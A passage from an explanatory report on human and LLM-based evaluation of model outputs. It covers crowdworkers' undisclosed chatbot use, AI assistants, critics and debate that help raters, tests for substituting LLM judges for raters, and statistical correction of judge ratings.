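Labels from an LLM can also make an LLM look more accurate than it is. When Chen and colleagues replaced their human labels with an LLM's, the measured accuracy of a detector using a close variant of the labelling prompt rose from 73.8% to 93.0%.

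Estimates of how often participants use LLMs to answer vary widely, and most come from surveys and writing tasks. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 through Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), two websites for recruiting paid participants. They flagged people who copied questions and pasted in outside text, or who admitted using an LLM. In the standard version of the survey, this was 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. Each group had only about 50 people, and nobody knows which answers an LLM wrote.

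*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, a larger study conducted on Prolific, found signs of AI use or other outsourcing in about 9% of 928 people between May and July 2025, despite measures to deter it. In a survey of about 800 Prolific users described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, roughly a third said they had used LLMs to help with open-ended answers at some point.

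Fully automated participants seem to be rarer. Phelim Bradley, the chief executive of Prolific, reports that his company compared ten platforms and found AI agents in at most 1% of cases outside MTurk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* gives 16% for MTurk, apparently from the same study. Prolific has a commercial interest in the result.

Many evaluators probably don't notice when crowdworkers use LLMs. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written responses from crowdworkers, including 58 who had done so to evaluate model outputs. Only 44 of the 100 had observed LLM use. The more experienced researchers had seen it more often, which suggests that others had missed it.

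The usual countermeasures have clear limits:

- **Asking people not to use AI.** On Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged nobody in a group of 50 who received this request, compared with four of 50 without it. The difference could be due to chance.
- **Asking people whether they used it.** Nobody on Prolific admitted doing so, including the people flagged.
- **Blocking copy and paste.** On MTurk, 29.4% of responses were then of very low quality, and another sign suggested that some people had disabled the survey's tracking code.
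- **Removing fast workers.** The suspected LLM users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six.
- **Test questions.** Suspected users in Xu and Malkin's study did worse on a comprehension question (67.4% correct against 90.9%), but those in the *Chatbots Are Undermining* study outperformed other participants.

Ratings are harder to protect from chatbot use than written answers because a rater who clicks a button has no text to paste. Software can record a rater copying the model's output, but not taking a screenshot or using a second device. Evaluators can include items that popular chatbots are known to judge wrongly. A rater who keeps making the same mistakes as one chatbot is probably using it, though an honest rater could make a few of them too. Supervised sessions are safer for important evaluations, but they cost more and limit who can take part.

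### What to publish

Releasing the data lets other people check for problems that the evaluator did not anticipate. Chen and colleagues, for example, plan to release their sentence labels so that others can replace the strictest-label rule. Niwa and colleagues recorded the passage and date behind each factual verdict, which matters because the answers to 46% of their questions can change over time.

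| What to publish | What others can then check |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating, with an anonymous code for the rater and the time and order of the ratings | Whether another aggregation rule or another sample of these raters changes the result, and whether a few harsh or careless people decided it |
| The rater pool, including recruitment, expertise, training, pay and exclusions | Whether a different pool reaches the same conclusion, and whether the excluded ratings would have changed it |
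| The full instructions, rating form and time limit | What raters understood by "quality" or "safe", and whether a repeat study gives similar ratings |
| The aggregation rule, including ties and disputed items | Whether the published score follows from the ratings, and how much depends on the treatment of ties |
| The outputs, exact model versions, source documents and date | Whether experts find errors that the raters missed, and whether people rated the model that the claim is about |
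| Results on planted and natural errors, separately for each model | Whether differences in false acceptance could explain the winner's lead |

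## Trials of AI models as assistants to raters or as substitutes

When raters secretly consult a chatbot, the evaluator cannot tell how much of a rating is the rater's own judgement. Evaluators can also use language models openly, either to help raters find mistakes or to do some of the rating.

### Explanations and critiques

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims with the help of either ChatGPT's explanations or a search engine's results. People were similarly accurate with either, and faster with explanations, but they relied too heavily on explanations that were wrong. Showing them arguments for and against a claim reduced this overreliance but did not make them significantly more accurate than search results did.

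An AI assistant can raise raters' average accuracy while lowering it on the claims the assistant gets wrong, where a human check matters most. Suppose raters are right 60% of the time without help, 90% with a correct explanation from the assistant and 30% with a wrong one. If 80% of the explanations are correct, overall accuracy rises to 78%, but accuracy on the claims the assistant gets wrong falls from 60% to 30%.

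Help from an AI assistant can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose models A and B are each right 60% of the time, and unaided raters accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones from both. An assistant related to B helps raters cut their false acceptance rate to 10% for A, but only to 25% for B, because it tends to miss the same errors B does. Raters then approve 58% of A's answers and 64% of B's. They judge both models more accurately than before, but B now appears better than A.

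OpenAI tried critiques instead of explanations in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), which describes CriticGPT, a model trained to point out mistakes in code. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. A critique of code is fairly easy to check because it points to a particular line, but a critique of a legal argument may be as hard to assess as the argument itself.

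*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, tested an AI assistant that helped raters check facts in model outputs. The assistant improved raters' accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its own label, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone.

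### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Each model has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, an incentive that a single assistant may not have.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether debates between language models help people answer questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story but the human judges could not, though a tool showed them which quotations were genuine. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two possible answers.

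That baseline is low because those judges had no evidence. The result shows that people can learn something from a debate, but not that a debate works better than giving them the story and enough time to read it. In earlier experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two rounds of written arguments did not improve people's accuracy on hard reading questions.

Debate may also help people who start with the wrong belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after advice from one model, but the gain was smaller for those with sceptical views, who needed the help most.

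These trials use questions with known answers, and in the reading trials one of the two answers is correct. In an ordinary evaluation, both answers may be wrong, and a debate could leave the rater confident in whichever wrong answer was argued better.

### Suggested labels

A cheaper way to help raters is to show them a model's suggested label and let them correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this on subjective tasks with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 ratings. The suggestions made raters more confident but not faster. Raters often adopted the suggested label, which changed the overall distribution of labels. Models scored better against these labels than against labels from unaided raters.

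The score rises because some raters change their labels to match the model's suggestion, and the model is then scored against those labels. Suppose models X and Y each match 60% of unaided yes-or-no labels, and their errors are unrelated. The evaluator shows raters X's answers, and a quarter of the raters who would have disagreed with X switch to its answer. X now matches 70% of the labels. Y drops to about 58%, because it matched 60% of the original labels on the switched items but matches only 40% of the new ones. The evaluator would report a 12-point gap even though neither model has changed.

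Raters who switch to an AI model's suggested verdict may have realized they had missed something, or they may be deferring to the model. On a subjective task, there may be no correct answer to show which happened. Evaluators can collect each rater's own verdict before showing the suggestion, and use only these unaided ratings to test models.

A label that a person has checked may still mostly reflect the model's judgement, since even the experts in *EduPanel* missed more than half of the planted errors.

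### The alternative annotator test

If raters mostly accept a model's labels, an evaluator may wonder whether to keep paying the raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for deciding. It requires at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items, and it compares the LLM judge with each rater in turn:

1. Leave out one rater.
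2. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the LLM, and the share who gave the same label as the left-out rater.
3. Count how often the LLM did at least as well as the left-out rater, and how often the rater did at least as well as the LLM. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the LLM's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the LLM, and is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
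5. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose three experts judge 100 outputs, and the LLM and the first expert are compared on how well each matches the other two experts. The LLM matches them better on 12 outputs, the first expert matches them better on 20, and they tie on 68. The LLM therefore does at least as well as the first expert on 80% of outputs, and the first expert does at least as well as the LLM on 88%. The expert's 8-point lead is well within the 20-point allowance, and the test gives a p-value of about 0.02. If the figures are the same for the other two experts, the LLM passes.

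So an LLM can pass even though every expert matched their colleagues better than the LLM did. With crowdworkers instead of experts, the same figures would give a p-value of about 0.36 and the LLM would fail. Passing means the LLM is good enough for its price, by a standard the evaluator sets when choosing the allowance.

Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten datasets. Given only instructions, none passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, where experts had rated summaries. Adding four worked examples to the prompt helped nearly every LLM and let two pass on SummEval. Asking the LLMs to reason step by step made the results worse in 45% of cases. On a dataset of skin lesion images, the LLMs passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

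Failing the test is weak evidence that an LLM is worse than people. The MT-Bench data had only about two raters per item, so the "remaining raters" were usually one person, and a comparison based on one person's ratings is noisy. The test is also harder to pass when raters often disagree.

### When each item has different raters

The alternative annotator test requires the same few people to judge all the items, which rarely happens with crowdworkers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a version without this requirement. It draws three or more human ratings for each item, replaces one with the LLM's rating, and compares agreement within the original and mixed panels. It then resamples the items many times to check whether the result could be due to chance.

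The default rule allows disagreement to rise by 10%. If human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44. The mixed panel's agreement must therefore exceed 0.56 by a statistically significant margin.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The LLMs passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), or in 95 (47%) when each used its best prompting technique. Trying several prompts gives an LLM more chances to pass by luck, so evaluators should confirm the best prompt on new items. The researchers recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is too little agreement for an LLM to preserve.

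Both tests use the raters as the standard, so neither can detect a mistake that all the raters share. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, a judge that always gives the majority's label gets a perfect score on their measure for comparing judges. An LLM can also pass the tests while disagreeing with a small group of the raters. Omar and colleagues suggest running their test separately within each group when such a group's views matter.

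### One rater or a whole panel?

Either test can show that an LLM is a reasonable substitute for one typical rater, but evaluators often want to replace a panel. An LLM that is only as good as one rater will be less accurate than a majority vote of several independent raters. Evaluators may hope that a panel of different LLMs will match the accuracy of the human panel.

Kohli, a researcher at Apple, tested this with nine LLM judges from seven model families. They judged 1,000 items from each of the three ChaosNLI datasets, with the majority of 100 human ratings as the reference label:

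| Dataset | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Equivalent number of independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
| αNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 |

Kohli estimates that nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time on MNLI. The actual judges tended to fail on the same items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

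Better aggregation did not help much. Dawid-Skene and accuracy weighting recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers. The equivalent number of votes was also about two in a test of pairwise preferences, so the problem is not limited to this kind of item.

Comparing a panel with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because an evaluator without reference labels does not know which judge is best. The average judge was right 67.5% of the time on MNLI (calculated from the published error rates), so the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than a judge picked at random.

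An "error" here also means disagreement with most of the crowd. If all nine LLMs interpreted the instructions more strictly than the crowd, Kohli's method would count the resulting disagreements as shared errors. By the same measure, human raters' votes on MNLI were worth 5.79 independent votes, but the comparison probably favours them because human raters also produced the reference labels.

Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026), in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, found that groups of LLMs could divide between labels in similar proportions to people on this type of task, but their patterns of disagreement differed from people's and their explanations varied less in style. So even when a mixed group of LLMs matches the human proportions, its members may not disagree about the same items as people, or for the same reasons.

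### When more than one rating is reasonable

Evaluators often choose an LLM judge by how well it matches human labels. This can select the wrong judge if raters saw more than one reasonable answer but could give only one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable.

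Suppose raters judge 100 comments, of which 20 are clearly toxic, 40 are clearly fine and 40 could reasonably go either way. When forced to choose, the raters give the arguable comments the benefit of the doubt:

| | 20 clearly toxic | 40 arguable | 40 clearly fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raters, one answer only** | Toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| **Raters, all reasonable answers** | Toxic | Both | Not toxic |
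| **Judge A** | Toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| **Judge B** | Toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |

Judge A matches all 100 single answers and judge B matches 60, so the usual check selects A. But if a children's website wants to hide every comment that could reasonably be called toxic, B makes the right decision on all 100 comments and A on 60. If the site wants to hide only clearly toxic comments, A is the better choice. The single answers cannot show the difference, because raters gave the same label whether they were sure or torn between two labels.

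In the worst case from experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs, the judge selected with the usual approach performed 31% worse than the one selected with the fuller ratings. The fuller ratings are also better when the decision depends on which answers people consider reasonable, as in the example.

Evaluators have to make assumptions to recover missing information about which other answers a rater would have accepted. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper, used existing toxicity ratings in which "not toxic" and "hard to say" had been merged. The researchers had to guess how often a rater who gave the merged answer would also have accepted "toxic". Of five judge models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the most consistent decisions when the assumed share was 20% or less, while Mistral Small did best at 30% and 40%.

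Adding a "maybe" option is a simple remedy if raters are told to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. In the researchers' simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

### Expert labels that hide the quality of a model

Expert labels may be too unreliable to show whether a judge is good. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) studied ratings of classroom teaching by experts, GPT models and encoders, which are language models that classify text instead of writing it. The encoders achieved the best results so far on standard metrics and even appeared "super-human". But methods that accounted for the unreliable labels showed that the models relied on spurious patterns, and that both models and people had racial biases.

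A model can look superhuman just because human raters are inconsistent. Suppose two experts' ratings correlate at 0.3, and a model's ratings correlate with an expert's at 0.4. The model appears to do better than a second expert. But the noise ceiling is √0.3, or about 0.55, so the model's correlation with noise-free ratings would be about 0.73 (0.4/0.55), which is respectable but leaves nearly half of the variance in those ratings unexplained.

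Correcting for noise does not remove a racial bias that most of the experts share. Detecting that bias requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as lessons of equal quality taught by teachers of different races.

Hardy estimates that adding GPT's labels to a process with human raters would make the ratings worse, while encoders could cut the cost of human raters by 80% on some tasks and reduce bias. These are calculations from existing ratings, so a trial with real raters might give different results.

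Agreement with human labels is therefore only part of the case for using an LLM judge. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist of 45 questions that also covers what the criteria miss, whose values they reflect and what harm a wrong result could cause. A checklist can make these choices visible, but someone still has to verify the answers.

### Correcting many judge ratings with a few human ones

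An evaluator doesn't have to choose between people and an LLM. In prediction-powered inference, the LLM rates every output, people rate a random sample, and the evaluator uses the sample to estimate how far the LLM is off:

estimate = LLM's average on all outputs + average of (human rating − LLM rating) on the sample

Suppose an LLM judge approves 80% of 10,000 outputs. People also rate a random 500 of them:

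| | People approve | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| **LLM approves** | 330 | 60 |
| **LLM rejects** | 15 | 95 |

On this sample, people approve 345 outputs (69%) and the LLM approves 390 (78%). The LLM's approval rate is 9 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 80% − 9 points, or 71%.

The 500 human ratings alone would have given an estimate of 69%, with a margin of error of about 4.1 points. The corrected estimate has a margin of about 3.4 points, which would take about 710 human ratings without the LLM, so the evaluator has saved roughly 30% of the human work. The saving is modest because the LLM and the raters disagree on 15% of the outputs, and even unlimited LLM ratings would not remove the uncertainty this disagreement causes.

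Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that corrections of this kind can at most halve the number of correct labels needed when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. This limit matters for evaluations of the newest models, for which a more capable judge may not exist.

Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, this method does not require separate estimates of t and f. But the human-rated sample must be drawn from the same set of outputs that the result describes. If people rate only easy outputs, or outputs from a different model, the LLM's error on the sample may not match its error on the rest.

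The correction also inherits any bias in the human ratings. On average, the LLM's ratings in the random sample match its ratings of all the outputs, so the LLM terms cancel:

expected estimate = LLM average + human average − LLM average = human average

The result estimates what people would have said if they had rated everything, whether or not they would have been right. Guerdan and colleagues similarly argue that problems in how evaluators collect human ratings also call these estimates into question.

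Suppose only 55% of the 10,000 outputs are correct, but people approve about 70% because many of the wrong answers are persuasive. If the LLM judge had approved exactly 55%, the correction would have added about 15 points, making an accurate figure wrong. Collecting more ratings would only narrow the margin of error around 70%.

The same happens in comparisons. In the earlier example, raters approved 62% of model A's outputs and 72% of model B's, although A was right more often. With enough data, prediction-powered inference would give 62% and 72% again, however good the LLM judge was.

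Fewer but more careful ratings may therefore be a better use of the money. Suppose specialists with sources and enough time check a random 200 of the outputs and catch the persuasive mistakes, so they approve about 55%. The LLM approves 80%, so it disagrees with them on at least a quarter of the outputs. The margin of error rises from 3.4 points to at least 6, but the estimate now centres on 55% instead of 70%.
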